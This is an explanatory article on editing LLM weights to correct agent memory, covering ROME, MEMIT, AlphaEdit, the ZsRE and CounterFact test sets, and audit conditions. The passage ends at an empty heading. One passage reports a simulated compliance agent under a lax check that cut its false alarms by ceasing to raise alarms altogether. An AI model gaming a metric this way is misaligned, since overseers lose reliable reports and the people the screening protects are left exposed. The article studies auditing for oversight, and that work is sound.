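# Editing the Weights of LLM Agents as an Auditable Way to Revise Their Memory

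## What is an LLM agent's memory, and what is a knowledge edit?

Knowledge editing is a set of techniques for changing a chosen fact in a large language model (LLM) without retraining it. A typical editor computes a small change to the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that produce its answers, and adds that change to them. Researchers built the first editors to keep models current and correct mistakes. Surveys of agent memory, such as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), now list editing as one way to update what an LLM agent remembers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) hoped that a better understanding of model internals would bring "more transparent and practical ways to edit, control, and audit models". An obvious concern is that memory held in weights lacks transparency and is difficult to update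 selectively, as Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Memory in AI*.

### Where an agent holds a fact

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop so that it can pursue a task over many steps. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes one turn of the loop, in which the agent receives an input (a user's message, a sensor reading or the output of a tool), consults its memory, takes an action and then updates the memory. The action may be a reply, but *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) also counts database queries, code execution, plans and messages to other agents. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that, without memory, relearns the layout of the code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

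A fact can reach the agent's decision from the prompt, meaning the text in front of the model at that step. The prompt has a limited size, so most agents also keep an external memory: notes, logs or a database outside the model, from which the agent copies relevant records into the prompt. And the fact may sit in the weights, where training put it. This is parametric memory, and the model draws on it without looking anything up. (A running model also carries temporary internal states, but these do not last.)

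A formula in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) keeps external and parametric memory apart. In simplified notation it is

$$a \sim f_\theta\big(x,\ R(q, M)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's output at a given step, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The model's inputs, usually combined in the prompt, are $x$, which contains the current observation and the agent's state, and $R(q, M)$, which is whatever the query $q$ retrieves from the external store $M$. Correcting a note in $M$ affects only the steps that retrieve the note, whereas editing the model changes $\theta$, which is used at every step.

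Suppose a firm runs an agent that drafts letters to the heads of large companies, on a model whose training ended in early 2026. In April of that year Apple (2026) announced that John Ternus would succeed Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September. ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026) covered the handover on the day. If a recent press release happens to be in the prompt, the agent will probably address its letter correctly. If nothing in the prompt names Apple's chief executive, the name has to come from the weights, and the weights still yield Tim Cook. (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues opened their 2022 paper with "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" as a fact that models recall well, and warned in the same sentence that models may recall obsolete information.)

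### What an edit replaces

Researchers who study editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editor ROME, defines an edit as replacing the current triple with a new one, $(s, r, o^*)$, in which only the object differs. For the letter-writing agent, (Apple, chief executive, Tim Cook) becomes (Apple, chief executive, John Ternus).

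The triple format is narrow. It has a direction, so the 2022 work treats "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate associations, and changing both takes two edits. It also has no slot for a date, so a triple naming a new CEO doesn't indicate that Cook is still the right answer to "Who ran Apple in 2020?" The triple also doesn't include Cook's move to executive chairman, which is a fact about a different subject that someone has to think to add.

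What should the edited model do with all the other questions it might get? Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, divide them into those inside the scope of the edit and those outside it. Write $x_e$ for the edited question, $y_e$ for the new answer, $f_\theta$ for the old model and $f_{\theta_e}$ for the edited one. The ideal result is

$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

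In scope are $x_e$ itself and its rewordings. Questions that merely follow from the fact fit this scheme badly, since their right answers differ from $y_e$, and they need a measure of their own. In the Apple case the measures come out like this:

| Question to the edited model | Answer after a good edit | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Apple? | John Ternus | Reliability |
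| Which person runs Apple these days? | John Ternus | Generalisation |
| In which city does Apple have its headquarters? | Cupertino, as before | Locality |
| At which university did Apple's chief executive study? | University of Pennsylvania | Portability |

Reliability is the share of edited questions for which the model's most probable answer is the new one. Generalisation is the same share measured on rewordings of those questions, and it is harder to achieve the more the rewordings differ from the originals. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that two inputs with the same meaning can differ in syntax, genre or even language, and an agent will encounter all of these differences.

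Locality is the share of out-of-scope questions that the edited model answers exactly as the old model did, even if the old answers were wrong. For example, if the old model's answer for the location of Apple's headquarters was San Jose, a perfectly local edit to an unrelated fact would preserve that error.

Portability is the share of follow-on questions that the model answers correctly. Yao and colleagues introduced it because the rewordings used at the time often changed only a word or two. Their tests replace the subject with an alias ("Who runs the maker of the iPhone?"), reverse the relation ("Which company does John Ternus run?") or require one more step of inference, as the university question does. That question also depends on where Ternus took his degree, and a model that never stored this fact will fail it even if the edit succeeded.

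Papers use different names for these measures. "Efficacy" usually means reliability, "paraphrase" scores measure generalisation, and "specificity" means locality. Many papers also check fluency, because a damaged model can repeat itself or, as *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports, produce the new object whenever the subject is mentioned.

### The standard test sets

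ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began in 2017 as a set of questions and answers about entities. *O-Edit* (2024) traces its first use for editing to De Cao and colleagues in 2021. *PMET* (2023) gives a sample record in which the question is "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", the old answer is Trinity College and the new answer is the University of Michigan. The reworded question replaces "attend" with "take part in", a stilted phrase typical of back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back to produce a variant.

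The new answers in ZsRE are often true, and a model may already give some of them. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested their editor MEMIT on 10,000 ZsRE facts, the unedited GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, gave the new answer to 26.4% of the questions. But versions of ZsRE differ. In the one used in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), the new answers come from the top predictions of a small question-answering model, so they are plausible but not necessarily true.

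Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact to close that gap. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a falsehood to insert, for instance that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The false object usually starts out less probable than the true one, so a model that gives it after the edit cannot be drawing on prior knowledge of the truth. However, unedited GPT-J already preferred the false object in about 16% of cases, so scores on CounterFact are most informative when compared with the unedited model's score.

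CounterFact also tests more strictly for side effects. ZsRE pairs each edit with a random unrelated fact, which the edit is unlikely to disturb, whereas CounterFact tests close neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old object is true. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, for example, the model should still place other things in Seattle correctly. On GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning barely changed the ZsRE score for unrelated facts (23.2%, against 24.2% for the unedited model), but it lowered the score on CounterFact's neighbours from 78.1% to 40.4%.

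Two evaluation choices affect how to interpret a high score. The first is the definition of success. In CounterFact's original scoring, an edit succeeds if the new object is more probable than the old one, whereas Yao and colleagues require the new object to be the most probable answer. An edited model that assigns 4% to Ternus, 3% to Cook and 20% to a third name passes the first test but fails the second. The second choice is whether edits accumulate. Evaluations usually test one edit at a time and restore the original weights before the next. An agent in service would instead accumulate its corrections, which researchers call sequential editing.

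The Apple correction has something in common with both sets. Like most ZsRE edits, it is true. But the model was trained on years of text supporting the old answer, so the edit also resembles those in CounterFact, which *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calls the more difficult set because its edits contradict what the model has learned.

### Four families of method

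The classification in Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, has four families:

- **Locate-then-edit** methods find the weights that appear to carry a fact and calculate a change to them; ROME, MEMIT and the more recent AlphaEdit work this way.
- **Learned editors** (the literature calls them meta-learning methods) train a second network to predict which weight change will produce a requested edit, as MEND does.
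- **Added-parameter** methods leave the original weights alone and attach new ones that carry the new fact; T-Patcher, for example, adds one artificial neuron for each mistake.
- **External-memory** methods store the new fact outside the model and retrieve it when a question seems to call for it.

Only locate-then-edit methods and learned editors change the model's original weights. Added parameters are a borderline case. Hu and colleagues class them as parametric memory, but of an "external" kind that an operator can detach. External-memory editing is hard to distinguish from what agents already do with their notes. One such method, IKE, puts the corrected fact in the prompt along with some demonstrations.

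### What editing is not

Retraining, which means building the model again from corrected data, is the most thorough remedy. But it can be prohibitively expensive for a large model, which is why researchers study editing.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a few new examples. It can install a fact, but in its plain form it has no mechanism for keeping the rest of the model unchanged. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J on CounterFact facts, the model gave the new answer to 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.5% of the rewordings, but only 1% of its out-of-scope answers stayed the same. On the same task, ROME scored 99.8%, 86.6% and 93.6% on these three measures. The boundary between fine-tuning and editing is not sharp, since some editors fine-tune the model but limit how far the weights may move, and *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) counts gradient-based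 fine-tuning as an editing method.

Unlearning removes information without replacing it, usually for legal, ethical or safety reasons. In the Apple example, it would stop the model from naming Cook without making it name Ternus. Du and colleagues classify editing as updating parametric memory and unlearning as forgetting. A separate operation, consolidation, turns recent experience into lasting memory. For memory stored in the weights, this means continual learning.

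Some agents now do this last thing themselves. In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), an agent that fills its context budget while working on a task distils the session into question-and-answer pairs and fine-tunes a small set of added weights on them before continuing. This stores memory in the weights, but nobody has chosen a particular fact or specified its old and new values, as they would for a knowledge edit.

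## Why might a weight edit count as an auditable correction?

A knowledge edit begins with a written request that specifies the intended change. The editor then computes the weight change as a matrix, $\Delta W$, which the operator can store. For the letter-writing agent, the operator could file the triple (Apple, chief executive, John Ternus), Apple's announcement as the source, the names of the people who requested and approved the correction, the time, and $\Delta W$. With ROME, $\Delta W$ takes little space to store because two lists of numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole matrix. An auditor with the old and new weights can subtract one from the other to confirm that the difference matches the $\Delta W$ on file and that no other weight in the model changed.

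### An edit as a named change

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) summarises what banks and their supervisors already expect to accompany a change to an agent that handles credit decisions: a cause, a test, an approver and a rollback path. Akhtyamov argues that a weight update supplies none of these naturally, because it is continuous and nobody can split it into named changes. Akhtyamov proposes freezing the weights and letting the agent change only its harness, meaning its instructions, tool-calling logic and the way its components fit together.

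That description fits ordinary fine-tuning much better than it fits a single knowledge edit. A training run on a month of news changes many weights at once, and no part of the change can be attributed to the Apple news alone. The Apple edit has a cause (the announcement), a test (the questions that check reliability, locality and so on), an approver if the firm appoints one, and a possible way to roll it back, by subtracting $\Delta W$. A proponent of editing can therefore accept the supervisors' standard and argue that a named edit meets it.

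This advantage is limited, though, because an operator can store any weight change, including one from fine-tuning, as the difference between two files. An edit adds a pairing of one change with one stated fact. Batch editing weakens that pairing because MEMIT can write thousands of facts in one operation, and subtracting the stored change removes them all. The pairing also exists only in the log. A reviewer can see that "John Ternus" replaced "Tim Cook" by comparing two versions of a text note, but not by comparing two versions of a weight matrix, which contain only numbers.

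Although a note is much easier to read than a weight edit, one reason to put a correction in the weights is that agents don't reliably use their notes. Du observes that they sometimes ignore retrieved records or apply them inconsistently, whereas a model with the fact in its weights "just 'knows' things". In *Position: Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece*, a paper on what kind of memory long-running agents need, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) credit editing with learning from a single instance and with long-term retention. An agent that has to learn of a new chief executive from one press release could benefit from both.

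Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, describe an "auditable closed loop", an operating procedure for changes made with ROME, MEND and MEMIT, as well as retrieval and fine-tuning. A proposed change must pass an admission threshold before it is rolled out in stages, with monitoring and a way to reverse it, and a certificate records what changed. To evaluate an edit, they compare the model's answers before and after it with retrieval turned off, so that the answers have to come from the weights. But their deployment principles put external memory first and call for edits in small steps, and they warn that sequential or batched edits readily affect more than their targets.

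### When should a correction go into the weights?

A good audit trail doesn't help much if nobody should have made the change. Chavira Juárez, Gonzalez Bravo and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Controlled knowledge updating in memory-enabled AI agents*. They argue that when new evidence arrives, the part of an agent that should change is the least invasive one that suffices. Invasiveness, as they define it, combines how much behaviour a change affects, how hard it is to reverse, how opaque its audit trail is and how much computation it uses.

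In outline, their rule sorts updates as follows:

- Uncertain or short-lived claims stay in retrieval or in the prompt.
- Information about one user or one task goes into external memory.
- Adjustments to the agent's manner may suit steering, which shifts the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone.
- Stable, well-supported corrections that apply across the whole deployment may go into a shared knowledge base or, "under stricter evidence and regression tests", into the weights by model editing. (A regression test checks that what worked before still works.)

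The agent can also choose to make no lasting change. If a user writes "keep it short today", the agent obeys and stores nothing. If the same preference appears in several unrelated sessions, the agent saves it to external memory. If an unverified instruction appears in a retrieved document, the agent should log it but not store it in any memory.

The Apple correction is about as good a candidate for editing as this rule allows, because Apple announced the change itself, the change affects every letter to the company, and it will probably last for years. Even here, the rule doesn't require an edit. Updating a shared knowledge base would also satisfy it and would usually be less invasive.

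Chavira Juárez and colleagues support this ordering with conceptual arguments and cite benchmarks and editing studies, but they run no experiments. They argue that better recall through retrieval doesn't settle which evidence should become a lasting part of the agent. They also argue that steering can adjust behaviour without changing parameters, while editing alters factual associations more directly and risks degrading what the model learned earlier. They sketch a test in which an agent receives new evidence, chooses where to store it or declines to store it, and then answers questions immediately and again after a delay, but they don't apply it to any agent. So they don't establish whether real edits would pass the regression tests they ask for, or how strong the evidence must be before an edit is worth the risk.

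They suggest keeping the records that link an edit to its evidence outside the weights. This helps the proposal a good deal, because the operator then doesn't need the model to remember why its memory changed.

### The case against memory in weights

Surveys of agent memory are mostly sceptical of parametric memory, which is stored in a model's weights. Du calls it hard to audit, hard to delete from and resource-intensive to update, and asks where exactly in the weights one would find a user's birthday. The passage covers fine-tuning and adapters (small sets of added weights) but not editors such as ROME. In calling updates resource-intensive, Du assumes that each new fact requires fine-tuning, which these editors were built to avoid. Hu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they write that storing new memory in a model's parameters requires retraining, although their table of such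 methods includes the editors MEND and AlphaEdit.

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, raise an objection that is harder to answer, because they discuss ROME and MEMIT by name. They rate external memory as having the strongest support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and parametric memory as having the weakest support for auditability and deletion. Their concern is how a system can "prove what it remembered and remove it when needed". An edit log records what the operator wrote, which doesn't establish what the system remembers. Han and colleagues don't rule out editing weights, but for safety-critical or privacy-sensitive uses they recommend pairing parametric memory with provenance records, edit logs and tests of whether an update changed only the intended behaviour.

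Another advantage of external memory is that developers can log when the agent reads it. Du recommends logging every read as well as every write, so that after a wrong answer a developer can see which records the agent retrieved. Weights have no comparable event to log, because the model uses them at every step. If the agent sends a letter to the wrong person, the operator can look up which notes were in the prompt, but no log will show whether a particular weight edit contributed.

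Pink and colleagues object instead that editing methods work on facts that are "inherently context-free" and so cannot tie the new knowledge to the agent's history with its environment. A note can record that a client reported the change at Apple on 1 September and that earlier letters went to Cook, but the edit installs only the new association. A human auditor can find the missing history in the edit record, but the agent can't unless someone puts the record in its prompt. If the client asks why last month's letter was addressed to Cook, an agent working from its weights alone has no record of the correction to consult. Pink and colleagues still see editing as one possible way to consolidate external records into the weights later.

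### Auditing the act and auditing the effect

Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "auditable". It can mean that someone can check who changed what, when, why and with which weight change, all of which a log can record. It can also mean that someone can check the edit's effect, that is, what the model now holds, which requires evidence from the model itself.

An accurate log of an edit doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the new fact. Suppose the firm's log for the Apple edit correctly records the triple, the source, the approver, the time and $\Delta W$, along with a test in which the edited model answered "John Ternus" when asked who runs Apple. The agent may still write to Tim Cook. The edit could work for a direct question but not when the agent is drafting a letter, a later edit could have disrupted it, or the server could still be loading the old weights file.

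There is evidence that something like this happens. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes edited memories as often unstable and prone to reverting to the old fact. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) introduces MEMENTO, a method that uses only prompts to recover what a model knew before an edit, and evaluates it on three models and five editing techniques. But MEMENTO also improves recall in unedited models, by 53.9% relative to standard prompting, and recovering an old answer doesn't establish that the old fact survives intact in any internal representation. Recovery also isn't always a fault, since the firm may still want Cook as the answer to questions about 2020. But if the edit was meant to remove a false statement about a private person, the firm needs to know that a prompt can bring the statement back, and it can't learn this from the edit log.

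Edits to an agent's harness, like edits to its weights, can fail to have the intended effect. Akhtyamov simulated a compliance agent that screens customers by their ownership structure, changed the screening rule partway through, and let a program propose repairs to the harness. A strict gate admitted a repair only if it reduced the relevant errors on a pool of past cases and kept almost all the correct answers correct. It admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals, none of which increased errors on a separate set of cases. A lax check admitted any repair that reduced the errors visible in recent work, and it let through 309 harmful changes. In many runs, the agent raised fewer false alarms because it had stopped raising alarms altogether.

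Each log record was chained to the one before it so that removing or reordering records could be detected, and all 540 logs passed verification. Six configurations could change their harness, and each had 90 runs, for a total of 540, so the verified logs apparently include those from runs that accepted the harmful changes. The simulation involved no language model or weight edits, but the Apple edit could similarly have a valid log and still be harmful if its only test were the question about Apple's chief executive.

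The firm may still need the log even if it tests the model. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) studies models trained on policies that later change, and its experiments include four adapters for the open model Qwen3-14B. Two of the adapters produced identical plans, so the firm couldn't tell from such output which policy a plan was based on, but a ledger could still separate stale derivations from current ones. The paper also shows that a tidy record can mislead. When the record of dependencies lacked one crucial link for each of six policy amendments, all six packages of records passed the custody check but failed an independent check against the current policy.

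### Seven conditions

A correction should be deliberate and recorded, because an auditor can check the act of correcting only if somebody chose the target beforehand and left a record that others can't secretly alter.

To audit the effect of a weight edit, the auditor has to check that the correction is effective, lasting and contained. It is effective if the model uses the new fact, and lasting if the model keeps using it through what may be months of operation and further edits. It is contained if unrelated answers stay the same. The model uses the edited weights for everything it does, so even a change confined to one matrix can alter those answers. Comparing weight files can't show whether this has happened, so the auditor has to test the model's behaviour.

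The last two conditions concern both audits. A correction should be reversible because it may turn out to be wrong. The operator can subtract a stored $\Delta W$, but must still check the effect to see whether the old behaviour returns. A correction should also be verifiable by an outsider. The operator who makes the edit usually also writes the log and picks the tests, so without outside verification both audits depend on trusting the operator.

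| Condition | What it requires of the Apple edit | How the edit could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Someone chose this fact and this new value for a stated reason | The agent picked up the name while training on its own sessions |
| Recorded | A tamper-evident edit record shows what changed, why and by whom | The weights differ from last week's and nobody knows why |
| Effective | The agent uses Ternus's name in answers, letters and inferences | It passes the test question and still writes to Cook |
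| Lasting | The correction survives further use and further edits | An edit about another company brings Cook back |
| Contained | Unrelated answers and skills stay as they were | The model names Ternus as the head of other firms |
| Reversible | The operator can restore the earlier behaviour | After rollback, the model names neither man |
| Verifiable by an outsider | An independent auditor can check both the record and the model | The firm's own log is the only evidence |

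These seven conditions overlap with the eight criteria that Chavira Juárez and colleagues propose for judging updates, which include interference, reversibility and auditability. Their list also includes efficiency, which the seven conditions omit because it doesn't make a correction easier to audit. The main difference is who does the checking. Under their criteria, an update is auditable if the system can report what changed, why, from what source and in which component. This test covers the act of updating and relies on the system's own account.

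None of the seven conditions requires the new fact to be true. A firm could deliberately install a falsehood and still meet all of them, including proper documentation. *EngramEdit* (2026), which presents an editor that works through a lookup memory inside the model, therefore says operators should verify factual updates, restrict editing to authorised users and audit the intended and unintended effects.

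## How is a fact written into the weights?

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all change the second weight matrix of one or more feed-forward layers in a language model. All three are based on the assumption that this matrix works like a lookup table, in which the internal representation of a subject retrieves the information associated with that subject.

### A layer as a lookup table

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (GPT-J has 28). Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and adds the output of each to the vector. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time and has two matrices. The first matrix, together with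 a simple nonlinear function, turns the token's vector into another vector, $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the output $Wk$.

Meng and colleagues treat $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as the value it retrieves. When the model reaches the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value adds some of the model's associations with that subject, such as Seattle. The idea, called linear associative memory, dates from 1972. The matrix $W$ stores all the pairs if $WK \approx V$, where the columns of $K$ are keys and the columns of $V$ are the matching values.

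$W$ has no row for Apple, as a lookup table on paper would, because all the pairs share the same numbers. Editing a fact therefore means finding a change to the matrix that gives one key a new value and disturbs the other keys as little as possible. The calculation assumes that training has left $W$ close to the best solution of $WK \approx V$. This is an approximation, because training never solves that equation directly.

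### Choosing the layer, the key and the value

ROME edits one layer, chosen by causal tracing. This method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carries information the answer depends on.

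Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, in layer 15 at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention, so their editing method, ROME, changes a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer.

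To get the key for the Apple edit, ROME next runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Apple", records $k$ at the chosen layer, and averages the results into $k_*$. Averaging helps because the key varies somewhat with the words before the name.

Gradient descent searches for the new value, a vector $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The chief executive of Apple is" with "John Ternus" when $v_*$ replaces the layer's output at "Apple". The weights stay fixed during this search. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Apple is a", so that the model still treats Apple as a company.

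The key represents Apple and depends very little on the question. In the prompt "Apple has its headquarters in", the model processes "Apple" before "headquarters", so the key is nearly the same as in the prompt about the chief executive, and the layer outputs nearly all of the new value. The matrix change itself doesn't restrict the edit to one relation, so the model will still answer "Cupertino" only if the differences between $v_*$ and the old value affect its answer about the chief executive but not about the address.

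### The rank-one change

With the key and value in hand, ROME computes the weight change in one step:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $W$ is the old matrix, so $Wk_*$ is the old value for Apple and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the correction. $C = KK^\top$ is the key covariance, which describes the directions keys commonly point in and is estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. $C^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited matrix returns exactly $v_*$ when given $k_*$. Since the numerator is one column times one row, every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the same row, which makes $\Delta W$ a rank-one matrix.

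A two-dimensional example makes the side effects visible. Let $C$ and $W$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key initially returns itself. Let Apple's key be $(1, 0)$ and the new value $(0, 1)$. The correction is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$, and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix now returns $(0, 1)$ for Apple, as intended. Suppose a similar company has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. The edit was not meant to affect this company, but its output shifts by $(-0.8, 0.8)$, from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0, 1.4)$. It receives 80% of Apple's correction because its key overlaps with Apple's by 0.8. Only keys at right angles to Apple's, such as $(0, 1)$, keep their old output. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so many more of them can be at right angles to each other, but similar subjects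 tend to have similar keys.

The covariance is there to reduce this spillover. Suppose keys along $(0.8, 0.6)$ are very common in the Wikipedia sample, so that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 6.76 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 4.24 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same edit now shifts the similar company by only about $(-0.19, 0.19)$. But it also shifts the key $(0, 1)$, which the first version did not change, by $(1.02, -1.02)$. The formula protects common directions partly by letting edits disturb rare ones more. An agent that deals mostly with subjects Wikipedia seldom covers may therefore get less protection than published tests suggest.

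### Many facts at once

MEMIT replaces the single key and value with a batch. Write $K_1$ for the matrix whose columns are the keys of all the facts to insert, and $R$ for the matrix of corrections, one column per fact. In one layer, Meng and colleagues set

$$\Delta W = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sampled keys, multiplied by a weight that is typically about 15,000. A higher weight favours old associations over new ones.

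ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value. MEMIT instead minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs, so it may write a fact only partially. If $C_0$ is the identity in the toy example, MEMIT gets only halfway to the new value and returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ for Apple. The operator also has to keep contradictory facts out of the batch, since MEMIT can't make both Ternus and Cook the answer to the same question.

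MEMIT spreads the change over several layers because earlier work had found that smaller changes make edits more robust. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. It first searches for the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. At layer 3, it writes one sixth of the correction needed to reach that vector. It then recomputes the keys and the remaining correction, writes one fifth of that correction at layer 4, and continues in the same way up to layer 8, where it writes all that remains.

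A MEMIT edit of the Apple fact alone changes six matrices in GPT-J, which makes the record harder to interpret. If the fact is edited in a batch of 1,000, its share of each $\Delta W$ also depends on the other 999 keys, because they all enter the inverse in the formula. An auditor could calculate that share, but it would differ from the change MEMIT would have made for Apple alone.

### Steering clear of preserved knowledge

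Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, object that methods like MEMIT trade new knowledge against old and tend to favour the new. AlphaEdit tries to avoid the trade by restricting the directions in which the matrix can change. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia triples in a matrix $K_0$ and computes a projection matrix $P$ that keeps only directions those keys don't use. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies

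$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the layer returns the same values as before for every key in the sample. The full update is

$$\Delta W = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method tries not to disturb, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which comes from a penalty on large changes. $P$ depends only on the sample, so the operator computes it once and reuses it for later edits.

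In the toy example, suppose AlphaEdit has to preserve the similar company at $(0.8, 0.6)$. Leaving out the penalty on large changes, the edit becomes

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1.33 \\ 1 & -1.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

Apple gets its new value and the similar company's value doesn't change. But the value for the unprotected key $(0, 1)$ shifts by $(1.33, -1.33)$, more than it did under ROME. If AlphaEdit has to preserve the value for $(0, 1)$ as well, no free direction remains in two dimensions and it can't make the edit.

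A real model has far more directions, but a sample of 100,000 keys leaves few of them completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01. This makes the guarantee approximate in practice, and it covers only knowledge that the sample represents. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the guarantee also assumes the editor has found the right token for the subject. In their reproduction on Llama 3 8B, the score for neighbouring facts still fell from 89% to 69% after 2,000 edits. If an operator claims that preserved knowledge is "provably" unaffected, an auditor should ask which keys were sampled.

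### Is the fact stored where the edit goes?

Meng and colleagues found some evidence for the reassuring idea that an edit writes the new fact over the old one at a known location in the weights. When they tried ROME at different layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL, the edits generalised best, on average, in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where they had also found the strongest effects with causal tracing.

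That agreement between averages disappears for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited each one at nine layers. They measured success as the gain in the new answer's probability, relative to the largest gain possible. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, whereas the tracing result explained 1.6%. Together they explained only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13).

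Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which leaves tracing little to predict. They also tried MEMIT and two forms of constrained fine-tuning, and varied the task, for example by erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance remained, but tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, so a ceiling effect does not account for its weak predictions. Tracing helped most on an artificial task that copied the tracing set-up, in which the edited model had to produce the true answer from a garbled subject.

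Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why an edit can work in a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be. Information about a subject may accumulate over many layers, and a strong enough change in one layer could override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think causal tracing shows where information passes through the model, which is a different question from where to intervene. Their experiments used short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters, so the result might not carry over to larger models.

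Later results are mostly consistent with this. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, searched for the best layer to edit for each fact in three models, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Using one fixed layer per model and dataset usually worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On a set of biographical edits, where the fixed layer did worst, it still scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in Gemma 3, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 for layers chosen by causal tracing. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing linked the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

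How closely tracing scores match editing success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Developers still use tracing to pick layers. *Moir* (2026) does so for six model configurations, and in Qwen3 the layer with the highest tracing score moved from 8 to 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. A layer chosen on the base version of a model may therefore be a poor choice for the version an agent runs on.

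Wang and Veitch (2025) argue in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a successful edit proves very little about whether the fact was in the edited layer. They edited a model's internal representations, not its weights, and found the best possible edit at each location they tested. Edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model for the target behaviour.

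The firm therefore shouldn't describe the Apple edit as correcting the place where the model stored Tim Cook's name, even though ROME can change answers. It can defensibly say that the edit changed one layer's output for "Apple" enough to make "John Ternus" the likelier answer. Other layers may still contribute to the old answer, which would help explain why prompts can sometimes recover information from before an edit. The edit record should include the layer number to show where the operator intervened, but the number isn't evidence that the old fact is gone.

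### Keeping each edit separate

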